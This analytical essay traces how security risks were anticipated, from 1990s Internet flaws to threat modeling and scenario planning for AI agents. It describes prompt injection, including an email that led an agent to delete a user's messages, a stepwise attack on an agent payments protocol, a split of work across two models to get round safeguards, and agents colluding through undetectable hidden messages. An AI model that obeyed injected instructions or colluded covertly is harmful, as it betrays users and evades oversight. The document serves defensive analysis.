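In May 1998, seven members of L0pht, a Boston hacker group, testified before the US Senate under aliases. One of them, Mudge, claimed that any one of the seven could make the Internet unusable for the whole country within 30 minutes by cutting the big network operators off from one another (Senate Governmental Affairs Committee, *S. Hrg. 105-609*). CBS News reported that some experts thought the group's claims might be hyperbole, and nobody has carried out the threat since. But the claim wasn't absurd, given an incident Bellovin describes in which an Internet provider wrongly announced that it had the best routes to most of the Internet. Even after the provider switched its router off, the world's routing tables took more than four hours to settle.

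Mudge also said that fairly simple cryptographic checks could have protected pagers, police data terminals and radio instructions to pilots, but that companies found it cheaper and easier to sell insecure products and faced no liability. His colleague Weld Pond contrasted these companies with a bicycle lock maker that would pay up to $1,000 if a thief stole the bicycle. The computer scientist Peter Neumann, who testified the same day, recalled asking a colonel at the Pentagon about computer security. The colonel replied that the Air Force had no such problem, and that he would be in real trouble if he admitted to one.

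The senators took the testimony seriously, but two years later the committee's chairman complained that the government still had no organization-wide approach to security, according to the committee's *Thompson/Lieberman Say Management, Accountability Must Be Enforced* (2000). The National Security Archive (2019) reviewed the hearing's topics two decades later and found that engineers had dealt with the Y2K date problem and that new controls had reduced the threat from insiders. It also found that power, transport and finance were still insecure, and that hackers working for foreign states, whom the chairman had asked about, had become a significant problem.

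### The designers' account

The people who built the Internet do not remember ignoring a known danger. David Clark, one of its chief architects in the 1980s, told The Washington Post in 2015 that he and his colleagues had thought about security. They knew some people were untrustworthy and expected to keep them out, but they gave much less thought to users who would attack each other. His 1988 paper *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols* does not include security in its list of the project's goals, the first of which was to keep communication going when parts of the network failed.

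Xconomy's *What ARPANET's History Can Teach Us About Cybersecurity* includes similar accounts from others. David Walden, who helped build the ARPANET's first routers, says that anyone who misbehaved at one of the sites would have been fired. His colleague Alex McKenzie says that nobody involved in 1969 expected a worldwide commercial network. He says they thought they were building a prototype, and that someone would learn from its mistakes and build a better version.

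Trusting one another made sense for such a small group, but some of the resulting designs became unsafe as the group grew. Berkeley's software, for example, relied partly on a rule that only a machine's administrator could use low-numbered ports, which are channels that programs use to communicate. In a laboratory with a few large computers and professional administrators, a request from a low-numbered port probably came from someone trustworthy. But as Bellovin points out, the user of a personal computer is also its administrator, so a request from a low-numbered port is no longer evidence that the sender can be trusted. The software could become unsafe without changing, because different people were connecting to it.

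Ware's task force had described this difference between closed and open environments in 1970, so the designers could in principle have foreseen the problem. At least some of them discussed it at a 1972 seminar, where Denning and others wanted the network to identify whoever was contacting a computer, a sort of caller ID. Most attendees opposed the idea because they thought users had a right to anonymity. Their decision reflected their values as well as a failure to anticipate attacks.

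The historian Bradley Fidler told Xconomy that the designers' account is incomplete. The Defense Department started work on an encryption system for its own network in 1973 and had it running by 1976. In 1983 the military moved its sites off the ARPANET because it considered the growing network a security risk. The military expected to suffer from any breach itself, and it paid for protection.

### Why it can pay to ignore a warning

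Ross Anderson explained this pattern in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001), arguing that insecurity results at least as much from bad incentives as from technical difficulty. Software tends to be more useful when more people use it, and switching to another product is costly, so a company that gets ahead early may win most of the market. It therefore makes sense for companies to release a product quickly and secure it later. Timberg (2015), in The Washington Post, quotes a former Microsoft manager who says that in the 1990s, employees whose features missed a release got no stock.

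Buyers can't easily correct this, because they can't tell a secure product from an insecure one sold with the same promises. They won't pay extra for security they can't see, so a company that spends money on it is at a disadvantage. Economists call this a "market for lemons", after George Akerlof's work on used cars.

Anderson's other main point was that the people who could fix a flaw often do not bear the losses it causes. When American bank customers disputed a cash withdrawal, the bank had to refund them unless it could prove them wrong. British banks could more easily leave the loss with the customer, and they became careless and suffered more fraud. Ware's *Computer Data Banks and Security Controls* (1970) had raised a similar concern about companies that store personal records for clients. Such a company might neither know nor care what its clients did with the data, so Ware wanted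 safeguards in place before the business spread.

An example with invented numbers shows how these incentives combine. A firm can release a product now and earn $10 million. Or it can spend six months and $1 million on security, during which a rival takes customers worth $4 million, reducing its earnings to $5 million. Whichever it chose, a breach would cost $50 million in total, of which the firm would pay 5% and its customers the rest.

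| In $ millions | Ship now | Secure first |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's profit before any breach | 10 | 5 |
| Chance of a breach | 20% | 2% |
| Firm's expected loss from a breach | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Firm's expected result | 9.5 | 4.95 |
| Customers' expected loss | 9.5 | 0.95 |

Even if the firm believes the warning, it does better by shipping now. Its gain from doing so equals its customers' expected loss, so together they gain nothing, whereas they would gain $4 million if the firm secured the product first. Liability alone would change the firm's decision only if a court made it pay more than about 56% of the cost of a breach. But if a regulation made the rival wait too, the firm would lose only the $1 million that the security work costs, and a share of just over 11% would be enough.

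Better information could also solve the problem. Securing the product costs the firm $4.55 million and saves customers $8.55 million in expected losses, so if customers could verify that the product was secured, they could pay enough extra to make the work worthwhile. This solution fails when the victims are not the customers. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian's observation that people might buy software to protect their own computers but spend almost nothing to stop those computers from being used against someone else.

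### How good the warnings were

People who tell this history tend to choose warnings that came true, and hindsight makes those warnings look clearer than they were. Bellovin's comments on his 1989 paper are a useful exception because he reviews his own predictions and marks several as wrong. He was right that recognizing machines by address was dangerous. Attacks that spread false routing information took years to appear, but spammers eventually used them. Similar attacks using the network's error and control messages never became a serious problem. He concluded that most security problems on the Internet came from buggy code, which he had deliberately left out of his analysis.

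Some of the warnings would also have been hard to act on. Ware's task force said that open systems were unsafe, but an engineer designing a network protocol could not have learned from this which feature to change. The task force even asked the Pentagon to relax its ban on shared computers, partly so that designers could gain experience.

Morris's warning is the strongest case for the view because it was specific. He named the software, showed that the attack worked and suggested defenses, such as having gateways reject data from outside that is labeled as coming from inside. So vague wording can't explain why so many machines were still vulnerable ten years later. But the experts may not have agreed at the time. Bellovin has heard that government analysts studied such attacks in secret and concluded that they were not feasible. The best fix also turned out to be a greater burden than he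 expected, because very large web servers open so many connections that a little extra computation for each one matters.

### AI agents released with known risks

Companies that sell AI agents have often described the main danger themselves. In August 2025, Anthropic announced a trial of a version of Claude that can operate a web browser. It also reported that indirect prompt injection had succeeded in 23.6% of attempts in its own tests without the new protections, and in 11.2% with them. In one earlier test, a malicious email had led Claude to delete the user's messages without asking. OpenAI released its Atlas browser, which includes an agent, in October 2025. A day later, its head of security called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem". In December, the company wrote that the problem was unlikely ever to be fully solved.

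These companies seem to have foreseen this kind of failure, and they took some precautions. Anthropic limited its first trial to 1,000 users, and OpenAI offered a mode in which the agent works without access to the user's accounts. When Microsoft added experimental agent features to Windows in late 2025, it left them off by default and warned that hidden instructions could lead an agent to leak data or install malware.

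The comparison with 1985 is also imperfect because Morris could suggest a repair that left the useful service in place. If Rescorla is right that nobody knows a robust defense against prompt injection, a company can't fix the vulnerability by spending six months on it. The dependable protection is to remove a connection, which makes the agent less useful. Companies that leave this choice to the user are betting that the extra usefulness is worth the risk.

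Ross Anderson's argument gives a reason to doubt that companies will always judge these risks well, because much of the loss falls on others. Some of those people never chose the product, such as a patient whose records pass through a transcription company's AI model. Publishing a warning helps users somewhat, but it doesn't tell them how likely they are to suffer an attack. Anthropic's 11.2% is the share of deliberate attacks that worked in its tests, and users would also need to know how often people attempt them.

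## The view that the risks can be derived from a system's design

A company that knows its agents can follow hidden instructions still has to find out which agents could leak what information, and through which tools. Many security and safety engineers think an analyst can find many failures before anyone builds the system, by going step by step through a diagram of its parts, the data that flows between them and what each part has permission to do. They mainly claim to anticipate what kind of failure could happen and where, and often the damage it would do. They claim much less about when it would happen or how likely it is.

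The GitHub demonstration fits the view well. Without running an experiment, anyone who drew a diagram of the whole setup could have seen a path from a stranger's issue, through an agent that could read private files, to a public page.

### Threat modeling and STRIDE

Security engineers call this kind of analysis threat modeling. It usually starts with a data flow diagram, which shows people, programs and stores of data as shapes, with arrows for the data that moves between them. The analyst marks the trust boundaries and then asks a fixed list of questions about each part or each arrow. A popular list is STRIDE, which Microsoft developed and which takes its name from six types of threat. In the GitHub demonstration, a stranger's text crosses a trust boundary on its way into the agent, and the agent's output crosses another on its way to the public page. STRIDE might give these answers:

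| Threat | Question | Answer for the GitHub demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Can someone pose as somebody else? | A stranger's issue can pass for the owner's instructions |
| Tampering | Can someone change things without permission? | A stranger can get the agent to edit the owner's files |
| Repudiation | Can someone deny having done something? | The pull request appears under the owner's account |
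| Information disclosure | Can data reach people who shouldn't see it? | Private files can end up in a public pull request |
| Denial of service | Can someone stop the system from working? | A flood of issues can swamp the agent |
| Elevation of privilege | Can someone exceed their permissions? | A stranger can in effect read whatever the owner can |

Several of these answers describe the same attack from different sides, so an analyst who misses it under one heading may catch it under another.

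An attack tree shows how an attacker could reach a particular goal. The goal is at the top, and branches divide it into smaller goals, joined by AND if the attacker needs all of them and by OR if any one is enough. Willison's three conditions for data theft would be joined by AND. *ThreatForest* (2026), a paper on generating such trees automatically, notes that STRIDE and attack trees both rely on an expert to model each system by hand. Some drawing tools suggest standard threats wherever an arrow crosses a trust boundary, but they leave most of the reasoning to the user.

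STRIDE has one version that questions each part of a system and another that questions each arrow between parts. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) compared teams using the two versions and found no significant difference in how many threats they found in a given time or in how many of those threats were correct. Microsoft's six questions apparently matter more than whether analysts ask them about parts or arrows, although one might expect questions about arrows to reveal more interaction risks.

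### Adding agents to the diagram

An ordinary data flow diagram suits conventional programs better than agents, because text that enters an agent's memory today may affect a tool call next month. *Securing Agentic AI* (2025), which analyzes an agent that monitors computer networks, argues that STRIDE and similar methods cannot follow a threat through an agent's memory, planning and use of tools. *ThreMoLIA* (2025), which introduces a threat modeling tool based on a language model, warns that ordinary security practice would probably miss threats specific to language models.

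A later test supports this. In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) gave diagrams of two deliberately flawed applications to Microsoft's STRIDE tool and to ThreMoLIA, a tool their team had developed. Microsoft's tool covered 39 of the 60 conventional flaws but none of the 10 flaws in an AI customer support feature.

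Two efforts aim to fill this gap. OWASP, a nonprofit foundation for software security, published a list of 15 threats to AI agents in 2025. The list includes poisoning an agent's memory and overwhelming the people who must approve its actions. The same year, the security researcher Ken Huang published MAESTRO, a framework that divides a system of agents into seven layers, from the AI model at the bottom to the wider ecosystem of agents at the top. The analyst looks for threats within each layer and threats that pass between layers. OWASP has also published a guide that uses MAESTRO to model threats in groups of agents.

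*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) applies MAESTRO to the Agent Payments Protocol, Google's standard for AI agents that shop. A "mandate" in this protocol is a signed record of what the user has authorized, and merchants and payment companies check the signature before money moves. Since April 2026, the protocol has also covered purchases that an agent makes while its user is away. The signatures protect a mandate from changes after signing, but they don't protect the catalog entries, tool results and messages the agent used to draw it up.

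One attack on their list starts with a user who wants a camera for no more than $50:

1. A second agent has the job of comparing each proposed mandate with what the user asked for. A recent update has loosened its instructions, so it now accepts differences that seem to have a good reason.
2. The merchant's catalog claims that a $50 purchase may need authorization for up to $80. Its price tool returns a range of $50 to $80 and leaves out who will receive the payment.
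3. The shopping agent draws up a mandate with an $80 limit and no restriction on who gets paid.
4. The second agent accepts the merchant's explanation and raises no alarm, so the user approves the mandate.
5. The merchant charges $80 for the camera.

Every signature in this attack is valid. Aviv and colleagues had no public deployment of the protocol to examine, and found the attack by going through the protocol's roles, stages and possible setups. They then built a test system and carried out attacks covering all eight threats they rated most serious. Because they designed the test system themselves, this shows that the attacks are possible but not that real shops will be vulnerable to them. It is still a good example of using a specification to find both what kind of failure can occur and where.

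### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

Threat modeling usually starts from the diagram, whereas System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the subject of Leveson and Thomas's handbook, starts from what people want to avoid. It grew out of Leveson's theory that accidents in complex systems often come from poor control over how the parts interact. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, summarize its four steps:

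1. **Losses and hazards.** A loss is a violation of something a stakeholder values, such as life, money or privacy. The analyst lists the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. The analyst also decides where the system ends, since designers can act only on what they control.
2. **Control structure.** The analyst draws a diagram of who or what controls each process, which actions each controller can take and what feedback it receives. A controller has a "process model", its picture of the thing it controls.
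3. **Unsafe control actions.** For each action, the analyst considers whether it would be hazardous for the controller to omit it, to take it, to take it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
4. **Causal scenarios.** The analyst works out why a controller might act unsafely. It may lack feedback, for example, or have a wrong process model. These scenarios lead to safety requirements.

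The software that shut off the Mars Polar Lander's engines had a wrong process model, because it interpreted false signals from the legs as a landing.

Rismani and colleagues tried the method on an early warning system for infections in premature babies, an automatic insulin system and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They concluded that the four steps apply to AI, with some adjustments for models whose workings are hard to inspect and whose outputs are complex.

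William Young and Nancy Leveson adapted STPA to security under the name STPA-Sec. In *An Integrated Approach to Safety and Security Based on Systems Theory* (2014), they argued that security teams think too much about attackers' tactics and should begin with the losses their organization cannot accept. The early steps are much the same whether the loss comes from an accident or an attack. In the last step, the analyst also considers how someone could cause an unsafe action on purpose.

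### The calendar agent, step by step

Doshi and colleagues adapt STPA to their calendar agent, whose email about a rescheduled meeting revealed the user's medical appointment. They first list the people with a stake in the agent's behavior, including the user and other invitees. They then identify what each person values and define a loss as harm to one of those values. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. Other invitees value timely communication, so another is hearing too late that a meeting has moved. Finally, they ask which agent actions could cause these losses and which losses are important enough to prevent.

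They don't set out a full control structure, but it is easy to sketch. The user controls the agent through requests and approvals. The agent controls the calendar and the outgoing mail through its tools, and it gets feedback by listing the events. For the action of sending an email, STPA's four types might give the following:

| Type of unsafe action | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent omits it | The agent moves the meeting and tells nobody, so a colleague named Bob turns up at noon |
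| The agent takes it | The email tells Bob about the medical appointment |
| Wrong time or order | The agent tells Bob the new time before the user has agreed to it |
| Stopped too soon | The agent emails two of the five attendees and stops |

The leak happens because all the details of the events enter the model's context when the agent lists them, and nothing marks which details are private. An analyst using STPA-Sec would add deliberate causes, such as a stranger's invitation containing hidden instructions to email out the whole calendar.

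Doshi and colleagues derive two requirements from their analysis. The agent's emails about an event must give only essential details and leave out private matters, such as the reason for a change, unless the user explicitly authorizes sharing them. The agent must also promptly notify all the other attendees whenever it changes an event. Neither requirement covers an email sent too early, which suggests that all four types are worth going through even when the main danger seems obvious.

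A computer can't reliably check a requirement such as "only essential details", so Doshi and colleagues turn the two requirements into more exact specifications:

- The details of an event are private from anyone who is not attending it, and information derived from them is at least as private. An email must contain nothing that is private from its recipient.
- Each call to the tool that changes events must be directly followed by an email to every attendee.

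They want a program outside the agent to enforce these rules by checking each tool call before it runs. The program would block some calls, require others, let safe ones through and ask the user about the rest. Asking about every call would be less safe than it sounds, because people soon get used to the requests and approve them without thinking.

The two specifications conflict more than they seem to. The agent moved Bob's meeting to 3 p.m. because of the medical appointment, so the new time partly reflects private information. On a strict reading, the privacy rule forbids telling Bob the new time, while the notification rule requires it. The design allows a step that declares some information safe to release, but somebody has to decide which information qualifies. A meeting time is usually harmless, though a colleague who saw enough meeting times might guess that the user has an appointment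 every Tuesday at noon.

### What the check in Alloy proves

Alloy is a language for describing a design in formal logic, and its Alloy Analyzer searches for ways the design can go wrong. Doshi and colleagues described the agent's steps, tools and messages in Alloy and labeled each piece of data by how confidential and how trustworthy it is. They defined a leak as private data reaching a tool not authorized to receive it. The analyzer went through every possible sequence of steps up to a fixed limit. It quickly found sequences in which private data went out in an email when the rules were absent, but found none when they were applied. With the rules, the agent could still create an event, move it and notify the participants.

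This is stronger evidence than successful tests, which cover only the sequences somebody tried. It also doesn't depend on the AI model behaving well, because the analyzer checks every sequence of calls the design allows, whatever led the agent to make them. If the rules hold, even an agent compromised by a prompt injection can't cause the leak as defined.

However, the result covers only sequences within the limit. Alloy's designer, Daniel Jackson, argues that most design flaws show up in small examples, which is a sensible reason for confidence but not a proof about longer sequences. The result also applies to a description of the agent, not a working product. Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the planned program that would check real tool calls, and a real agent might be able to bypass it in a way the description omits.

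The most important assumption is that the labels are right. If a calendar tool labels a medical appointment as public, the rules will let it through. Doshi and colleagues think a company can probably trust the labels on its own tools. They want a further safeguard when agents pick tools from an open market, such as restricting agents to trusted vendors or certifying the labels. Attackers would then have a reason to target the labels, so an analyst should add the labels to the diagram.

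### Threats that a structure permits

The methods described so far start from a particular system. In *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) apply similar reasoning to networks of AI agents in general. They adopt an "anticipatory posture", describing threats that the structure of such networks makes possible but that have not yet been widely observed, so that designers can prepare while the systems are still taking shape. By contrast, they see MAESTRO as mainly covering known threats to deployed systems.

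They define multi-agent security as the study of threats that arise or grow because agents interact, directly or by changing an environment they share. The definition also covers defenses, how much those defenses reduce performance and cooperation, and the points where agents deal with people and institutions. Hammond and colleagues had earlier treated multi-agent security as one of seven factors that can make groups of agents fail.

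Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest several dimensions to add to the usual description of an attacker:

| Dimension | What the analyst asks |
|---|---|
| Source of intent | Did a person want the harm, did it arise from what an agent learned, or was it a mixture? |
| Delegated autonomy | How much does the agent do without a person directing it? |
| Position in the network | Which agents can the attacker influence, directly or through others? |
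| Radius of influence | How far do the effects spread from agent to agent? |
| Control over goals | Can the attacker set or change what agents are trying to do? |
| Access to shared memory | Can the attacker leave something behind that affects agents later? |

The remedy depends on where the harmful intent comes from. Restricting who can use an agent may stop a malicious person, but it won't help if the agent learned the harmful behavior in training. An analyst should also consider that the attacker could be a growing coalition of agents rather than a single agent.

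Their ten categories of threat range from privacy failures to attacks through robots' sensors, and the evidence for them varies. One of the better-supported categories involves combining models with different strengths. They cite an experiment by Jones and colleagues (2024) in which a capable model with strict safeguards and a weaker model without them each produced vulnerable code less than 3% of the time. When the researchers divided the work between the two, the success rate rose to 43%. This result supports the design view, because one can predict the attack by thinking about what each model lacks. It also poses a problem for the view, because the attacker makes the connection between the models, so it might not appear in either company's diagram.

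Secret collusion has a stronger theoretical basis. Agents that share a secret key can hide messages in ordinary-looking text so well that, in theory, no statistical test can detect them. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues conclude that designers need to limit the harm agents could do by colluding undetected. If they are right, some threats can only be dealt with through a system's structure, for example by ensuring that two agents together can't do much more damage than either could alone.

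The fact that a system's design permits an attack is weak evidence that anyone will carry it out. Bellovin's review of his own predictions included attacks that were possible in theory but never became a serious problem. A list of possible attacks is useful while the design is easy to change, because a precaution may then be worth taking even if the attack never comes. The list is less useful to a company that already has a hundred agents running and can fix only a few things this year.

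### Choosing the right losses

STPA can find only the failures that lead to a loss on the analyst's list. If a team worried only about missed meetings, it would count the email about the medical appointment as a success, because Bob heard about the change promptly.

Defenders of the method can reply that losses are much easier to list than attacks, because people value a fairly small number of things. Asking what each stakeholder values helps analysts notice things they would otherwise forget. An analyst who asked this about travelers would soon list their physical safety, which covers the late cab ride to a hotel in an unsafe neighborhood.

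This method works less well when people disagree about what counts as harm. Rismani and colleagues point out that everyone agrees an airplane crash is bad, while many harms attributed to AI are disputed or depend on context. Analysts also differ in how they draw the system. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) expect that other analysts working from the same sources would produce different control structures and hazards. They argue that the method makes these judgments visible, so others can challenge them. That is an advantage over an expert's unexplained opinion, as long as someone with a different perspective reads the analysis.

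A diagram can also omit something its author doesn't think of as data. A diagram of a web browser in 2010 would have shown encrypted requests crossing the network, and an analyst asking about information disclosure might well have answered that eavesdroppers couldn't read them. But the compression leak worked through the length of the requests, and few people would have drawn an arrow for that. An analyst using the method could have found the leak only by asking, as Kelsey did, what an eavesdropper could still see, and most analysts probably learned to ask that after 2012.

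### Agents without a fixed diagram

Doshi and colleagues chose a calendar agent because it has a narrow task and only three tools. They concede that general-purpose agents are hard to secure this way, since nobody can state precise requirements for a system that might do almost anything. A coding agent can also write new programs and make new connections, so a diagram of the system may be out of date within a day.

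One reply is to diagram what an agent could do instead of what it is supposed to do. The agents in the screenshot leak had permission to create public repositories, so a diagram of their permissions would have included a path from internal images to the public web, even though nobody expected them to use it. But a diagram for a powerful agent would include a huge number of paths, most of which the agent will never take.

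An analyst can also group similar systems. The payments protocol lets companies arrange their agents and tools in many ways, so Aviv and colleagues sorted these setups into five types, adding a type only when it exposed at least one threat that the existing types did not. They could do this only because the protocol fixes the roles and the order of steps in a transaction, whereas a general-purpose agent has no such fixed structure.

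Carlucci and colleagues instead diagrammed the organization around the agent. They analyzed a generic AI company that uses coding agents on its own software, relying on what leading companies have published about their safeguards. Their diagram didn't depend on what the agents were working on. It showed, for example, that the published rules named someone who could expand an agent's use but no one who could cut it back. It also led them to ask whether a 30-minute delay in monitoring was too long for agents that work quickly. The companies may have internal arrangements they haven't disclosed, so these gaps in the public record may not exist in practice.

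This kind of analysis can be done for almost any agent, but it is less specific. A company could learn from it that someone needs to be able to stop an agent in time, but not that a particular agent will post billing records to a public page.

### How much the methods find

The most informative experiment would give the same system to two groups of experts, one using a method and one working unaided, and compare what they found with what later went wrong. Researchers have mostly compared one method with another, or software with people. Leveson and Thomas's handbook comes fairly close. It reports that STPA found everything older methods found and more, and that in some cases only STPA found the cause of an accident that had already happened but that the analysts hadn't heard about. These results are impressive if typical, but Leveson and Thomas developed STPA and are its leading advocates,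 and the other groups used older methods rather than unaided judgment.

Language models have made such comparisons easier to run. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) compared 56 threat models from six tools with lists by human novices and experts for two biometric identification systems. The tools' threats were somewhat similar to the human ones, but the tools performed poorly overall, especially at finding the threats that experts found.

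Experts' lists are an imperfect standard because experts miss things too. Adamov and colleagues avoided this problem by using applications with known flaws. ThreMoLIA, running on OpenAI's GPT-5, covered 65 of the 70 flaws, compared with 39 for Microsoft's tool. The 65 is somewhat inflated because it combines two differently prompted runs for one application. With only the basic diagram and description, ThreMoLIA covered 46 of that application's 63 flaws, compared with 35 for Microsoft's tool. Tools also lost no points for listing irrelevant threats. Many of the flaws were familiar weaknesses within a single application, so a high score is weaker evidence that a tool can anticipate risks that arise between systems.

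Aviv and colleagues' comparison is more relevant to interactions. They ran STRIDE-GPT, a tool that applies STRIDE with a language model, once for each of the five setups of the payments protocol. It produced 124 threat scenarios, which fully or partly matched 32 of the 48 threats in their own catalog and added no new ones. Two outside reviewers judged the other 16 to be genuine and distinct. STRIDE-GPT did best on attacks that make a mandate seem to come from the wrong party, matching eight of nine, which makes sense because spoofing is one of STRIDE's categories. It matched only three of the seven threats that would make it impossible to determine afterward who was responsible. The comparison was rather uneven, though, because it set five automated runs against months, or nearly months, of work by a research team.

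Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, use language models for STPA, which is slow and tedious by hand. Their software lists every combination of a controller, one of its actions and one of the four types of unsafe action, and the model must fill in each combination or explain why it doesn't apply. The calendar agent's three tools would give 12 combinations. This guarantees that the model covers everything in the control structure. But the model also draws the control structure, and the software can't detect a missing controller. Tetteh and colleagues warn that without safeguards such tools may cite safety standards that don't exist or produce requirements too vague to test.

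Results like these go out of date quickly. In *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025), the most accurate model reached 72% in sorting threats to mobile networks into STRIDE's categories. The models tested included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now well behind the best. When Tetteh and colleagues had models analyze the analysis software itself, a strong pair recovered all eight safety rules the team had derived for running it, and a weaker pair recovered three. Better models will probably make it much easier to answer the questions an analyst already has, but it is less clear how much they will help with questions nobody has thought to ask.

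### Ranking the threats

Asking the same questions at every connection can produce more answers than anyone has time to deal with. Tetteh and colleagues' software found between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. An unranked list that includes both a leak of a client's records and a slightly late email may not help a company much more than a general warning would.

Analysts can keep the list of threats short by considering the stakes from the start. In a case study with the car industry, *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019) compared a team using ordinary STRIDE with a team using a version focused on the most important risks. The first team recorded 27 threats and the second 13. Neither recorded any incorrect threats, but about half of the first team's entries lacked a clear attack or weakness, so the number of usable threats was similar. The study had one team for each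 method, so its results are only suggestive.

The threats can also be scored afterward. Aviv and colleagues used a system that adds ten factors specific to AI agents to 11 standard measures of how easily someone could exploit a flaw and what the effect would be. Only eight of their 48 threats reached the "high" band in any setup. Eight independent raters then scored a sample of 25 threats, and 111 of their 120 ratings fell in the same band as the original score.

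The ranking is therefore fairly reproducible, though raters who share a rubric can agree and still be wrong. The scores also measure a threat's severity more than its frequency. The camera attack needs a dishonest merchant, a poorly reviewed update to the second agent's instructions and a user who accepts the explanation for an $80 limit. Analysts cannot tell from the protocol's design how often all three will occur together.

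## The view that scenarios should come before probabilities

A company with a long list of threats could next ask experts how likely each one is. People who favor scenarios think this is often premature because the list is incomplete. Scenarios leave likelihood aside and are mainly useful for revealing kinds of failure that nobody had thought of.

Suppose a company lists ten ways its agents could leak data, and experts give each a 1% chance of happening in the next year. The company might conclude that its chance of a leak is just under 10%. If the list omits agents that post screenshots on public pages, that figure leaves out the danger, and more careful estimates for the ten listed leaks won't reveal it. The experts could add a few percent for "something else", but the company still wouldn't know which precaution to take.

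### ENISA's threats for 2030

ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ran a large scenario exercise between March and August 2022. Mattioli, Malatras and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Emerging Cyber Security Threats and Challenges for 2030*, describe how it worked:

1. The project team collected about 120 trends from published research, with at least two reliable sources for each.
2. Six workshops, each with five experts, discussed political, economic, social, technological, legal and environmental trends and picked out the most important.
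3. The team wrote five scenarios, each combining five of these trends drawn at random. Groups of two or three cybersecurity experts invented a character who lived in one of these futures and wrote a short science fiction story about that person. Then they looked for ways to attack that world.
4. ENISA's experts rated each threat's impact and likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiplied the two numbers. They added two points if the threat was novel and took off two if ENISA had already published it.

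The random draw brings together things people wouldn't normally connect. One scenario combined a shortage of fresh water with smart cities, insecure elections and powerful telecommunications companies. This is a sensible way to look for interaction risks, which also come from combinations.

The exercise produced a list of 21 threats. Attacks through the software supply chain ranked first, with a score of 25. Mattioli and colleagues expected products built from many components to contain unmonitored interactions, and therefore unforeseen vulnerabilities. They anticipated interaction risk only in general terms, and their example, a backdoor in a popular code library, is a flaw in one component. They also concentrated on deliberate attacks, so an accident like the screenshot leak was largely outside their scope. Their description of AI abuse covered corrupted training data and criminals' use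 of AI, but not indirect prompt injection.

Mattioli and Malatras (2024), in *Foresight Cybersecurity Threats for 2030*, report a revision from the autumn of 2023. It used a Delphi survey, in which experts give their judgments separately and can revise them after seeing the group's answers. ENISA invited 33 experts, of whom 24 took part and 13 were highly active. Some threats moved a long way in a year:

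| Threat | Rank in 2023 report | Rank in 2024 report |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks through software components | 1 | 1 |
| Shortage of security skills | 8 | 2 |
| Unpatched and outdated systems | 15 | 4 |
| Disinformation campaigns | 2 | 7 |
| Abuse of AI | 10 | 9 |
| Damage to digital infrastructure from natural disasters | 20 | 10 |
| Cyberattacks enhanced by AI | 16 | 16 |

The new ranking did not adjust for novelty, which explains part of the change. Its scores have two decimal places, which suggests more precision than they have. For example, attacks through software components scored 17.71, but an expert who gave them the average impact rating and a likelihood one standard deviation below average would have ranked them about sixth. Mattioli and Malatras acknowledge that the likelihoods have no statistical basis.

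One participant criticized the survey in their response, warning that rating known threats up or down creates blind spots because it can't reveal threats outside the current list. The revision gives this some support, since participants suggested four new threats, including excessive trust in algorithms, but the ranking covers only the original 21. ENISA's *Cyber Threats* page still presents the 2024 top ten.

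### Threatcasting

ENISA took its third step from threatcasting, a method that starts with an imagined attack and works backwards to the present. Vanatta and Johnson (2018) explain in *Threatcasting* that participants meet for one or two days and imagine the world ten years ahead. They can think more freely at that distance because most of their current projects and bosses will be gone, but the date is close enough to keep their scenarios from becoming pure science fiction.

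Participants listen to experts and write down their main points in numbered lists. Groups of three or four then roll a 20-sided die to decide which points must be true in their future. Each group writes a story about a person in a particular place who has a problem. The group then retells the attack from the attacker's side, asking what technology, training and help the attacker would need.

Next, the group works backwards and marks "gates" and "flags" on a timeline. Gates are actions that defenders could take to prevent the attack or limit its damage. Flags are events that defenders can't control but that would indicate this future is approaching.

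At a 2017 workshop in Arizona, one group imagined a tech billionaire named Gill, whose team builds an AI that distributes electricity efficiently in cities. A friend who runs a university in a small, wealthy Middle Eastern country persuades him to move the team there. In 2027, the team discovers that the government is using the AI to direct a robot army, which attacks a neighboring country's power grid at the points where damage will cause the most havoc. The group's gates included identifying AI research with military uses and building spare capacity into critical systems. Its flags included growing commercial incentives to develop AI and a state with plenty of money but little technology.

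One useful idea in the story is that software that can work out how to run a grid well may also be able to work out how to damage it. A grid operator could therefore guard its optimization software as closely as its passwords. But the flags are too vague to be useful warnings. Commercial incentives to develop AI were already strong in 2017, and there have long been rich countries with little technology of their own. A better flag would be a foreign government gaining access to a grid-control program.

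### The Fraunhofer study of interacting AI

In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), researchers at the Fraunhofer FOKUS institute in Berlin, apply scenarios to interacting AI systems. Neither earlier exercise was mainly about such systems. They define systemic risks as risks of events that significantly impair a system of people and technology, or a large part of it, or that may seriously damage social values, assets or goods. Such an event can matter even if it is improbable. They focus on emergent risks, which arise from interactions between agents and which nobody could deduce from each agent's behavior alone.

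They developed a diagram language called Agentology to describe these interactions. Its structure diagrams have separate symbols for predictable programs, unpredictable programs and people. Different lines show one agent informing another, two agents communicating, or agents influencing each other by changing their shared environment. Someone drawing an ordinary data flow diagram could easily overlook agents that influence each other only through, say, a market price. Process diagrams show the order of events, with dashed arrows for feedback and higher levels for patterns that emerge from many agents' behavior.

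Darius and colleagues sort the patterns with a classification by Jochen Fromm, which depends on the feedback between a whole system and its parts:

| Type | Feedback | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | None from the whole to the parts | A mechanical watch |
| IIa | Reinforcing and dampening effects that balance | People correct AI errors on the web, so models trained on it stay accurate |
| IIb | Effects that all push the same way | Models train on one another's errors and get worse |
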